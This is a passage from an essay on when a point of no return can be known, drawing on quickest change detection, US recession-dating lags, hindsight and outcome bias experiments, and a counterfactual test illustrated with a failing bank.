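Suppose the shell is made of light and has the mass of a billion suns. Inside it the shell's gravity cancels out, so the observer's instruments read zero. A shell of that mass becomes a black hole when its radius shrinks to about 3 billion kilometres, which light crosses in 2.7 hours. Any flash the observer sends less than 2.7 hours before that moment will meet the shell too late to escape. When the last flash that can escape leaves the observer, the shell is still 6 billion kilometres away. Because the shell travels at the speed of light,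 no warning can arrive ahead of it, and the observer will notice nothing for another five and a half hours. *Black-to-White Hole Scenario* (2020) remarks that a horizon could be forming across the reader's page right now.

The comparison with an event horizon is useful for showing that careful measurement may reveal nothing at the crossing. It breaks down because an event horizon's position today depends partly on later events, whereas a lost option is already lost, whether or not anyone knows it. The managers of the failing bank in the first section could not raise capital in April, and nothing that happened in May changed that. The lost option resembles Darwin's glacier rather than the length of the war, because it did not depend on what happened later.

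Only the word "last" needs later events to confirm it, because lost options can return, and even the Ideal Chronicler could not have ruled that out in April. Setting a time limit means we don't have to wait forever, and physicists do something similar. *Black holes reconsidered* (2011) notes that later events could always alter the position of a horizon, so in practice people have to consider times that are long enough rather than infinite.

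### What a failed rescue shows

The Chronicler could record that no investor bought the bank's shares in April, but not whether any would have bought them at half the price. The only direct way to find out whether an option is still open is to try it, and the result is often hard to interpret.

Suppose the managers do offer new shares in April and find no buyers. Perhaps the bank was past saving, or perhaps the managers asked too much, approached the wrong people or gave up after a week. If an observer initially put the chance that the bank was past saving at 50%, the failure of an attempt that would save a savable bank only one time in five should raise that chance to 56%. The failure of an attempt that would save a savable bank nine times in ten should raise it to 91%. People who disagree about how good the attempt was will therefore draw different conclusions from the same failure, even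 if none of them is biased.

Repeated attempts from the same point would give better evidence that recovery was unlikely, but historical events can rarely be rerun. The software agent described in the previous section failed in all 32 attempts when researchers restarted it just after its decisive step. At the usual 95% confidence level, 32 failures rule out any chance of success above about 9%, while a single failure rules out only a chance above 95%.

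Trying to use an option can also destroy it. Once newspapers report that nobody wants the bank's shares, depositors may withdraw their money. In that case, the failed attempt takes the managers past their point of no return, although a historian may later cite it as proof that they had passed that point before they tried.

A successful rescue is much better evidence. If the bank is still open at the time limit, its failure was not inevitable when the managers acted, whatever anyone believed. Someone who defines the point of no return as an 80% probability of failure can still argue that the managers had passed it, because they had only one chance in ten and were lucky. Others may say that the bank would have survived anyway, in which case the managers had not passed the point of no return but the rescue achieved nothing. Researchers rarely study such cases because a bank that survives looks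 much like one that was never in danger.

### Late harm and mixed signals

People who cannot test their options watch for signs of harm, and harm often comes late, as it did for the crew that flew on for nearly six hours after crossing the boundary. The delay also varies from case to case, so an observer cannot subtract a fixed lag. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research dates the turning points of the US economy, and the bureau's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* compares these dates with unemployment. Unemployment went on rising for 15 months after the recovery began in March 1991, but for only four months after the recovery of June 2009. In 2007 it started rising before the turning point, climbing from 4.4% in May to 5.0% in December, when the economy peaked.

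Signs that come before the harm are mixed with signs that mean nothing. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this the central explanation of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American intelligence could read Japanese codes, but *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) describes how the information was scattered among different agencies. Some of it was lost in the surrounding noise, and some was delayed or never got through. The 9/11 Commission's official report on the attacks of 2001 quotes Wohlstetter in its chapter "Foresight—and Hindsight": "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal fits several conflicting explanations.

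A small calculation can separate the effect of noise from that of poor organisation. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that an enemy is preparing an attack. A sign such as a change of radio codes appears in 80% of months with preparations and 10% of months without. An analyst who sees the sign should put the chance that the enemy is preparing an attack at 7.5%, because the sign is a coincidence in about twelve months for every one in which it is genuine. Now suppose three agencies each see a different, independent sign of this quality. Each agency, reasoning perfectly, would put the chance at 7.5%, but someone with all three files would put it at 84%.

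Sharing the files would have solved the problem in this example, but at Pearl Harbor it might not have. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reconstructs what an analyst who updated probabilities correctly could have concluded in the days before the attack. Its model treats the stages of the enemy's plan as hidden states, revises the probability of each state as reports come in, and forecasts how the crisis will develop. It also treats missing reports as evidence. The Japanese fleet had stopped transmitting, and American intelligence misinterpreted this silence, which was quite informative. Even with the silence included, the probabilities of the possible attacks stayed relatively low. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the analysis might still have been valuable to commanders, because the consequences of an attack were so severe. But those consequences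 could justify a warning without giving commanders good reason to believe that an attack was coming.

In the same model, each response needs a minimum lead time, and a warning that leaves less time comes too late for that response. If moving the ships out of harbour takes a day and manning the guns takes an hour, the commander loses the first option 24 hours before the attack and the second an hour before it. Both deadlines depend on when the attack comes, which the commander doesn't know until it starts.

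The economist Thomas Schelling lists causes of surprise in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces part of it. A better organisation could reduce some of these causes, such as procrastination, internal disagreement and everybody's assumption that somebody else is handling a danger. But Schelling also lists people's failure to act before they are certain that the moment for action has come, and by then they have usually missed it. An unbiased observer who waits to be sure has the same problem, and statisticians have worked out the minimum time needed to become sure.

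### How long the best detector needs

The theory of quickest detection began with factory inspectors who wanted to know when a machine had gone out of adjustment. Measurements arrive one at a time, scattered around an average that shifts at some unknown moment. The inspector wants to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the shift without stopping the machine too often when nothing is wrong.

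*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. In its example, the data shifted at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. With one alarm threshold, the detector flagged the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold half as high, it would have flagged the shift sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

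Their detector uses the cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. Each observation x receives a score, the logarithm of how much more probable x is after the change than before it. For a shift of half a standard deviation from an average of zero, the score is 0.5x − 0.125, with x in standard deviations. An observation of 1 scores 0.375, and one of −1 scores −0.625. The rule adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. The average score is −0.125 before the change, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and +0.125 afterward, so the total climbs.

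The average score after the change is the information per observation, D. For a shift of m standard deviations it equals m²/2. If γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms, then

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and limiting false alarms to one in γ observations requires about ln(γ) units before the alarm. The delay is therefore about ln(γ)/D observations, and as γ grows, no method that relies only on the data so far can do better. For a shift of half a standard deviation, D is 0.125, so with γ = 1,000 the delay is 6.9 / 0.125, or about 55 observations.

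For this example, 55 is too high because a threshold of ln(1,000) is stricter than necessary and would produce a false alarm only about once in 14,000 observations. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) shows how to calculate the delay for a particular γ instead of approximating it. In this example, the calculated average delay is about 31 observations when the change comes at the worst moment for detecting it. CUSUM has the shortest possible delay by that measure, so an unbiased observer with the same data and the same tolerance for false alarms cannot improve on it.

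The formula more reliably predicts how the delay grows. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated the same half-deviation shift and found that the delay increases linearly with ln(γ), at the predicted rate of 1/D, or 8 observations per unit. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 18 observations to the delay. Halving the shift makes D four times smaller and the delay roughly four times longer.

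Collecting 31 observations takes a month if they arrive daily and more than two and a half years if they arrive monthly. The wait is much shorter when the signal is strong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates D at 3.5 for a signal of 33 numbers recorded with each token (a word or piece of a word) as a language model starts to make things up. With one false alarm per hundred tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens.

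All these figures are valid only if the observer knows how the data behave before and after the change, and if the change affects the data. Observers of politics rarely have that knowledge. The braking car's instruments did not show when it became too late to stop. If the crossing affects nothing that anyone measures, D is zero and the delay has no upper limit.

### How long economists take to date a recession

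The start of a recession is a turning point rather than a point of no return, and an easy one to detect by comparison. Government agencies measure the economy every month, and economists have many earlier recessions to learn from. The NBER still takes months to announce one:

| Peak (recession begins) | Announced | Lag (months) | Trough (recession ends) | Announced | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
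| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The National Bureau of Economic Research's dating committee announces peaks in the US business cycle about 7 months after they occur, on average, and troughs about 15 months after. In 1991 and 2020, the recession had already ended when the committee announced that it had begun, and in 2001 it was in its final month. The committee announced the 1980 recovery in July 1981, the month the next recession started.

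Part of the delay comes from how a peak is defined. The NBER defines it as the month of highest activity followed by a significant decline, and a recession has to last more than a few months. "The economy peaked in December 2007" is therefore a narrative sentence, and complete data on December 2007 could not have established it. The committee similarly had to judge whether the downturn of 1981 was a new recession or a continuation of the last one, and it decided partly by how far the economy had recovered in between.

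The committee also chooses to wait until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred, and it has not changed a date since its creation in 1978. In quickest-detection terms, it has set γ extremely high, which delays its announcements by months.

Finally, it waits for the figures to be revised. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the annual revision lowered US industrial production by about 1.4 percentage points relative to January 2025. A revision to the third quarter of 2026 raised annualised growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.9 points. Compared with the current figures, the first releases overstated industrial production and understated GDP growth.

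### What later observers gain

Some of the advantage of hindsight is illusory, because knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement of what was foreseeable. Later observers also have a real advantage, because they have more documents and better figures, such as the revised production data. The 9/11 Commission notes that the bare facts of an event become clearer as more documents become available. For a point of no return, the most useful documents are often those the other side kept secret, such as orders already given or the terms an opponent would have accepted, so even a participant with perfect judgement could not have used them at the time.

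Later observers also know how events turned out. Danto thought that coming after the event was an advantage for historians. *Danto's Dialectic* compares his argument to Kant's philosophy: the conditions that sceptics treat as barriers to historical knowledge make that knowledge possible. Only someone who comes later can say that the war lasted thirty years or that investors never returned.

Statisticians can measure this advantage. Xie and colleagues distinguish real-time detection from retrospective detection, in which the analyst searches the whole record for the date of the change. For the same shift of half a standard deviation, an analyst who knows the averages before and after the change, and has long stretches of data on either side, can choose the most likely date. That date will be wrong by about 12 observations on average, as often too early as too late. Another thousand observations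 would hardly reduce the error, because data far from the change contain almost no information about exactly when it happened. With monthly data, even an unbiased historian with the complete record would typically misdate such a change by about a year.

The third advantage is having comparison cases, which can help with the next event as well as the last one. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) describes a rule for spotting recessions from two series, unemployment and job vacancies. Each series produces occasional false blips, as unemployment did in June 2003, but rarely at the same time. The rule therefore uses whichever of the two indicators is lower at any time. This removes most of the noise, so the rule can signal a recession at a threshold of only 0.3 percentage points. It identifies every US recession in the data used to build it, without a false alarm. According to *Learning to Detect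 Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), the rule detects recessions with an average delay of 1.2 months and a maximum of 3 months, compared with 2.7 and 7 months for an earlier rule that uses only unemployment.

These delays are much shorter than the NBER's, but the people who designed the rules already had the NBER's dates and could adjust the threshold to fit past recessions. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* argues that economists should choose rules by how well they perform on recessions not used to build them. The risk of fitting a rule too closely to past recessions grows with the number of rules tried. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) started from 95,832 candidate indicators, and the selected combination signals Japanese recessions an average of 0.06 months after they begin. But the errors have a standard deviation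 of 2.72 months, so the average is close to zero mainly because early and late signals cancel out.

Even so, a rule of this kind can be tested on each new recession. A historian who believes that a particular week was a government's last chance to avoid a war has far fewer comparable cases to test this against, and most of those have no agreed date either.

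## Correcting for knowledge of the outcome

A historian looking for a government's last chance to avoid a war already knows that the war came. Nobody can put that knowledge aside at will, and it affects how likely the war seems to have been in each of the preceding months. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, mostly by comparing how people judge the same evidence with and without knowing the outcome.

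If knowing that a disaster happened makes it look more likely at every earlier date, a rescue will look less likely at those dates, and investigators will date the point of no return too early. In the first section's example, the chance of a successful rescue fell from 90% to 10% over eight years, or ten percentage points a year. An investigator who underestimates that chance by ten percentage points throughout will date the point of no return a year too early.

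### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on the effect began with the doctoral work of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, and four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read the same text with an added final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. This sentence was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the passage and rated the relevance of each fact in it.

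One passage described the war that the British began in November 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and had trouble even finding the enemy. Their troops suffered from heat and cold, and all but one of the commanders met with minor defeats. The average estimates, from groups of 20 students, were:

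| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate when the text ended with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, and ran two of the four events twice with different students. In all 24 resulting comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable, by an average of 10.8 points. The smallest rise was 3.6 points, and the largest was the 23.4-point rise for the British victory.

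Fischhoff called this tendency to see reported outcomes as relatively inevitable "creeping determinism". Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, and nearly all the others thought events could have gone differently. A historian who writes that no option remained therefore claims more than almost any of these students did. But even a modest shift in judged probability is enough to change the date of a point of no return if that date depends on a probability threshold.

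The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a scale of one to seven, while students who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Historians make similar judgements when they choose which documents to quote, so the outcome can influence the evidence their readers see as well as the conclusions they draw from it.

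In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, but this made little difference. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who had read no ending, and the average rise was 9.2 points. The Gurkha war was the exception. Students who tried to ignore the British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had read no ending, and two of the other three endings seemed slightly less likely to the students who had read them. Fischhoff attributed this to chance, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people.

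A third experiment is closer to what historians do. Students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. On average, guessers who had read the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than guessers who had not. Those who knew the ending seem to have worked out what they would have thought and assumed that the other students had thought the same. An investigator who asks what a minister must have believed in June can make the same mistake.

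### Replications and the size of the effect

Larger replications were needed because these groups were so small. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found that knowing the outcome shifted answers by an average of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). It also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), in which people judged how likely a scientific study was to produce a particular result. With 608 participants, the effect was d = 0.40.

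*Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) reports a rerun of Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, which found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is so far from symmetric around 0.12 that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

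The research-training network FORRT keeps an online atlas of replications, which lists one more failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. According to its entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Pinto studied depressive symptoms, as Seda and colleagues did, and stated the main result in almost the same words. The two reports may therefore describe the same data, so it is safer to count them as one failure.

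The Brazilian sample was less than half the size of Chen's, but whether it was too small depends on how large the effect really is. Fischhoff's design has five groups for each event. If the participants were evenly divided, each group had about 86 people in Brazil and 178 in Chen's study. The chance that a comparison of two such groups would detect a real effect, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

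| True effect (d) | Groups of 86 | Groups of 178 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 63% | 91% |
| 0.12 | 12% | 20% |

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, found a small average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. The middle row corresponds to this average. The Brazilian study could easily have missed an effect of that size in any one comparison, but would almost certainly have detected one as large as Chen's.

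The most likely explanation is that the effect varies with the people and the material. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that it depended on how familiar people were with the task, and that it was unusually large for general-knowledge questions. Subtracting a standard ten points therefore can't correct a historian's estimate.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings. It concentrates on studies Fischhoff especially likes, so it is more useful as a guide to the field than as a count of successes and failures.

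### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The term "hindsight bias" now covers several effects that can occur separately. In one, people remember their own predictions as closer to the truth than they were. In early 1972, just before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Memoirs and interviews recorded after a disaster can be distorted in the same way.

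Knowing the outcome can make an event seem inevitable ("it was bound to happen") or foreseeable from what somebody could have known at the time ("I knew it would happen"). People who wrongly see the event as inevitable date the point of no return too early. If they wrongly see it as foreseeable, they assume that somebody could have recognized that point earlier than was possible, which makes the people who missed it look careless.

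Impressions of foreseeability and inevitability can even move in the opposite direction to memory. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had 91 people listen to 16 everyday stories and imagine themselves in them. On 100-point scales, the participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable each outcome was, and whether they expected it to be good or bad. After hearing the stories again with their endings, they recalled their expectations and rated foreseeability and inevitability again. Their memories of what they had expected shifted towards the real ending by about 7 points, consistent with hindsight bias, but they rated the outcomes as about 13 points less foreseeable and 8 points less inevitable than before.

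Part of the reason may be that the participants had mostly expected things to go well, but half of the endings were bad. Groß and Bayen also point out that the stories contained nothing to explain how they ended. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes a theory that people who learn of an outcome look for causes that fit it and give less weight to facts that don't. In this theory, the outcome seems more inevitable when such causes are easier to find, and the bias does not appear if people find none. Histories of disasters are full of explanations, so their readers are more likely to resemble Fischhoff's students than Groß and Bayen's listeners.

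Fischhoff compared reasoning from an outcome back to its causes with solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. The procedure for finding a viability kernel also works backwards, but it deletes a state only after checking every move from that state, whereas a person explaining a war usually follows only the path that events took.

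People may show hindsight bias without knowing the outcome. Von der Beck gives the example of flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014. Nobody knew what had happened, but many people had a theory. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible guess about an event could produce a hindsight bias about as large as definite knowledge does. Someone who merely assumes that a cause is lost may therefore start to see its loss as inevitable.

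### Wikipedia before and after the event

Wikipedia keeps dated copies of every earlier version of its articles, so researchers can compare a text from before an event with one from afterwards. Von der Beck describes a comparison of this kind in which most articles showed no hindsight bias. Articles on disasters did show it, since their later versions, unlike the earlier ones, presented information in a way that suggested the disaster had been likely and foreseeable.

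The difference might have meant that Wikipedia is less biased than individuals, or that the events in the other categories would not have biased anybody. To find out, Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress (2020), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, studied people and a Wikipedia article about the same state election. They surveyed some participants before and after the result. Others read versions of the article from before and after it, and rated how strongly each version suggested a particular result and how foreseeable and inevitable it made that result seem. The individuals showed hindsight bias but the article did not, and a statistical analysis gave substantial support for the absence of bias in the article. This is good evidence about one election, but it does not remove the problem with disasters.

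Von der Beck suggests that disasters create a particular need for explanation. Wikipedia requires its articles to be based on reliable sources, but an author can meet that requirement with sources that all suggest the disaster was likely, without having looked for any that suggest otherwise.

Some of the change in these articles may be legitimate. In the days after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the public knew that an earthquake and a tsunami had caused it, and learned only later that the plant's staff had been unprepared. Even an unbiased author who added this fact would make the accident look more likely than it had seemed before. The author would be biased only if they gave such facts too much weight or left out facts that had made the plant look safe.

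In further experiments, von der Beck found that writers pass their own bias on to their texts, and that reading such a text can increase the reader's bias. People mostly try to date points of no return for disasters, the category in which even Wikipedia was biased.

### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias, a related error, is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when somebody made it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five studies of medical decisions and gambles. Students rated the thinking behind a decision as better, or the person who made it as more competent, when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

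The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Each judged 15 cases, and some remembered how they had rated a decision when they saw it again with a different result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the study in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom saw one case with one result. In every version, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the patient or his doctor decides to go ahead, depending on the version.

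Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, the operation raises the patient's expected remaining life from 10 years to 13.8 (0.92 × 15). On a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct), participants rated the doctor's decision at 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. They rated the patient's decision at 1.76 and 0.90. The differences were 1.1 standard deviations for the doctor's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, both larger than the effects in either of Chen's experiments.

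Not everybody would call this an error. Most participants thought they should take the outcome into account, and "correct" can mean either that a decision was reasonable or that it worked. But the difference also appeared among participants who said outcomes should not count. It was 0.64 for them, with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.21 to 1.08).

Baron and Hershey thought that an outcome could influence such ratings either directly or through hindsight bias, in which case the death makes the risk look greater and the greater risk makes the decision look worse. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) tested for this indirect influence in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked people in Britain and Germany how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable that was, and how good the decision to give them to London had been. People who rated the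 Games as more successful thought better of the decision, as did those who found the success more foreseeable. These two associations were independent, and there was no evidence that perceived success improved ratings of the decision by making the success seem more foreseeable. The results are correlational and can't establish what causes these judgements, because the study did not manipulate anyone's view of the Games or question anyone beforehand.

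If the two biases are independent, correcting one may not correct the other. An investigator might accurately estimate the chance the failing bank had in April of recovering and still condemn the managers because it failed. Likewise, people who attempt an unlikely rescue may get credit for good judgement when it succeeds, even though the odds were as bad as they had seemed.

### How much revision the outcome justifies

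Some of what psychologists call hindsight bias may be correct reasoning. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), argues that learning the outcome should often make people more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. One reason is that the outcome is a clue to what that evidence was. For example, a briefing can't tell jurors everything a long-serving railway employee has seen, so if they learn that a train later derailed, they have some reason to think that what the employee saw was alarming.

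The outcome can also help people who have all the evidence but aren't sure what it implies. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives a 0.999 probability that an exposed person will get the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right, and the data had strongly supported predicting cancer all along.

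A less extreme example makes it possible to calculate how large a revision is justified. Suppose an examiner reads the bank's files for April and can't decide whether the risk of failure by December, even with the best rescue available, was 0.9 or 0.3. If both seem equally likely, the expected risk is 0.60. The examiner then learns that the bank failed. A failure is three times as probable if the risk was 0.9, so the examiner's credence in that figure should rise from one half to

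(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

and the expected risk should rise to

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

(The two results are the same only by coincidence.) The examiner should therefore revise the risk from 0.60 to 0.75. Only revision beyond 0.75 is bias, so an examiner who ends up at 0.85 has overestimated the risk by 0.10. If the bank had survived, the examiner should, by the same reasoning, have lowered the expected risk to 0.375.

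In general, if the possible risks have mean μ and standard deviation σ before the examiner learns the outcome, the justified estimate afterwards is μ + σ²/μ. In the example, σ is 0.3, so the estimate rises by 0.09/0.6, or 0.15. An examiner who is certain that the risk was exactly 0.6 has no reason to revise it.

This revision can justify changing the date given for the point of no return. If an investigator counts the bank as lost once the risk of failure exceeds 0.70, April qualifies only after the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Whether the managers should have known is a separate question. If the doubt was about losses that nobody could have seen in April, their best estimate was still 0.60. If it was about what the files implied, as in Hedden's cancer example, the bank's failure is also some evidence that the files should have worried them more.

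The outcome also justifies only one revision. Suppose a second examiner starts from the first examiner's revised credence of 0.75 in the higher risk and revises it again because the bank failed. The expected risk rises to 0.84, although nobody has learned anything new. Readers of a history can make the same mistake if they adjust the author's estimates for an ending that those estimates already take into account.

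By the same formula, even the largest shift in Fischhoff's first experiment might have been reasonable. A student who thought it equally likely that the passage implied a 6% or a 62% chance of a British victory would start with an estimate of about 34%, and should raise it to about 57% on learning that the British won. That is a great deal of doubt, but these students had only 150 words about a war they had never heard of. Fischhoff accepted that some revision could be proper, and that there was no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four balls drawn are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise above 50%. It rises to 57% if every mixture was equally likely at the start. But they believed that in real life people often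 make an outcome seem less surprising without learning anything of this kind.

Hedden's defence is harder to apply to memory, because what someone predicted last year is a fixed fact. The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that shifting a remembered estimate towards the outcome can still be reasonable. People who have half forgotten their estimates must guess them, and those who usually predict well should guess that they gave a high probability to what happened. A commenter objected that replacing a past estimate with a present one is about as far from rational as anyone can get.

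A large set of recorded predictions could help settle the matter. If people know how good their predictions usually are, they may guess wrongly what they had predicted about one surprising event, but over many events the errors should cancel out. The errors did not cancel out in the study of Nixon's trips. Many events that people had originally called very unlikely did happen, but people remembered giving a low probability to hardly any of them. They apparently overestimated how well they had forecast. However, all the events came from two trips by one president, so the study is a weaker test than the same number of predictions about unrelated events would be.

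In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues against Hedden that psychologists often recognise both of Hedden's points and design their studies around them, and that there is ample evidence for both biases. The research on outcome bias supports this reply. Baron and Hershey made sure their students understood that they had all the relevant information, so the result could not be evidence of anything else the decision-maker knew. In the bypass case, participants also knew that the risk of death was 8%, so σ was zero and one death justified no revision. Their ratings still changed by about a standard deviation.

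Hedden allows that people may shift too much or for bad reasons, such as protecting their self-esteem. The disagreement is mainly about how often this happens. Nobody has a general answer for historical cases, because the answer depends on how uncertain a careful reader would have been before learning the outcome, and few historians record that.

### Remedies

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, although helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2021) describes several attempts to reduce the bias for use in criminal law, some promising and others unsuccessful.

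One way to reconstruct a past perspective is to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons why a different outcome might have seemed likely. Von der Beck cites several studies in which thinking about alternatives reduced the bias, apparently because it reminded people how uncertain things had been. Someone investigating the bank could use the documents from April to write the most convincing account of how it might have survived. But the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found in experiments that imagining alternatives in detail can make them seem too likely.

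Hedden warns that such techniques may make judgements worse if much of the original shift was justified. In the bank example, a technique that returned the examiner's estimate to 0.60 would remove a correct revision along with any bias.

Blinding means hiding the outcome from the person making the judgement. Legal scholars have proposed it for juries, who must often decide after an accident whether somebody was negligent. But Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, points out that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, and a blinded jury loses that evidence.

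The two aims are compatible if the steps come in the right order. A reader who doesn't know the outcome can first estimate the risk and say how uncertain the estimate is. The investigator can then reveal the outcome and calculate how far it justifies revising the estimate, rather than relying on intuition. For the bank, the reader would get anonymous files from several banks, including some that survived, because a reader given only one file would guess that the bank had failed.

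Hindsight can still influence readers who don't know the outcome if someone who knew it chose or wrote the evidence. Fischhoff took the Gurkha passage from a history of the period, and the passage's first sentence says that "the consolidation of British power" involved serious war. This is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, because nobody in 1814 could have known that British power would be consolidated. So even the students who weren't told an ending read a text written in hindsight.

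Knowledge of the outcome cannot influence documents written before it. Such documents also help correct false memories. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure how far people's recollections had shifted only because they had the original answers. The most useful records state a probability and a deadline, as the participants' answers about Nixon did, but ministers and bank managers rarely write these down, and they may word what they do write to protect themselves if things go wrong.

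Records written at the time help to show when people realized they had passed a point of no return, but not when they actually passed it. For example, a minister who wrote in June that war could still be avoided may have been wrong.

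## Testing whether an outcome could still have been avoided

To find out whether that minister was wrong, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the government had acted differently in June. Historians and political scientists have argued for more than a century about how to do this responsibly. Most of their rules fit into a procedure of six steps:

1. Fix a date, and name the actor, the outcome, the threshold and the time limit.
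2. List the options the actor had on that date, by a stated standard of availability.
3. Imagine that the actor took one of them, and change as little else as possible.
4. Trace the consequences, including other people's responses.
5. Ask whether the same outcome would have come about by another route before the time limit.
6. Repeat with the other options and then with later dates, until no option reaches the threshold.

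The bank in the first section failed in December, after investors had stopped buying its shares in April. Suppose an investigator now discovers that a larger rival was looking for a bank to buy that spring. The investigator asks whether the managers could have kept the bank open until the end of the following year, and requires a chance of at least 50%. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

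| Month | Option | Chance of finding a buyer | Chance that the bank then stays open | Chance of avoiding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sell new shares | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| April | Sell new shares | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| April | Sell the bank to the rival | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| May | Sell the bank to the rival | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| May | Sell branches | 90% | 20% | 18% |

If the two options were independent, managers who tried both in May would have had a 38% chance of avoiding the outcome, which is still too low. The point of no return therefore comes in April, a month later than it seemed when new shares were the only option considered. Because lost options can become available again, the investigator should also check June to December before settling on April.

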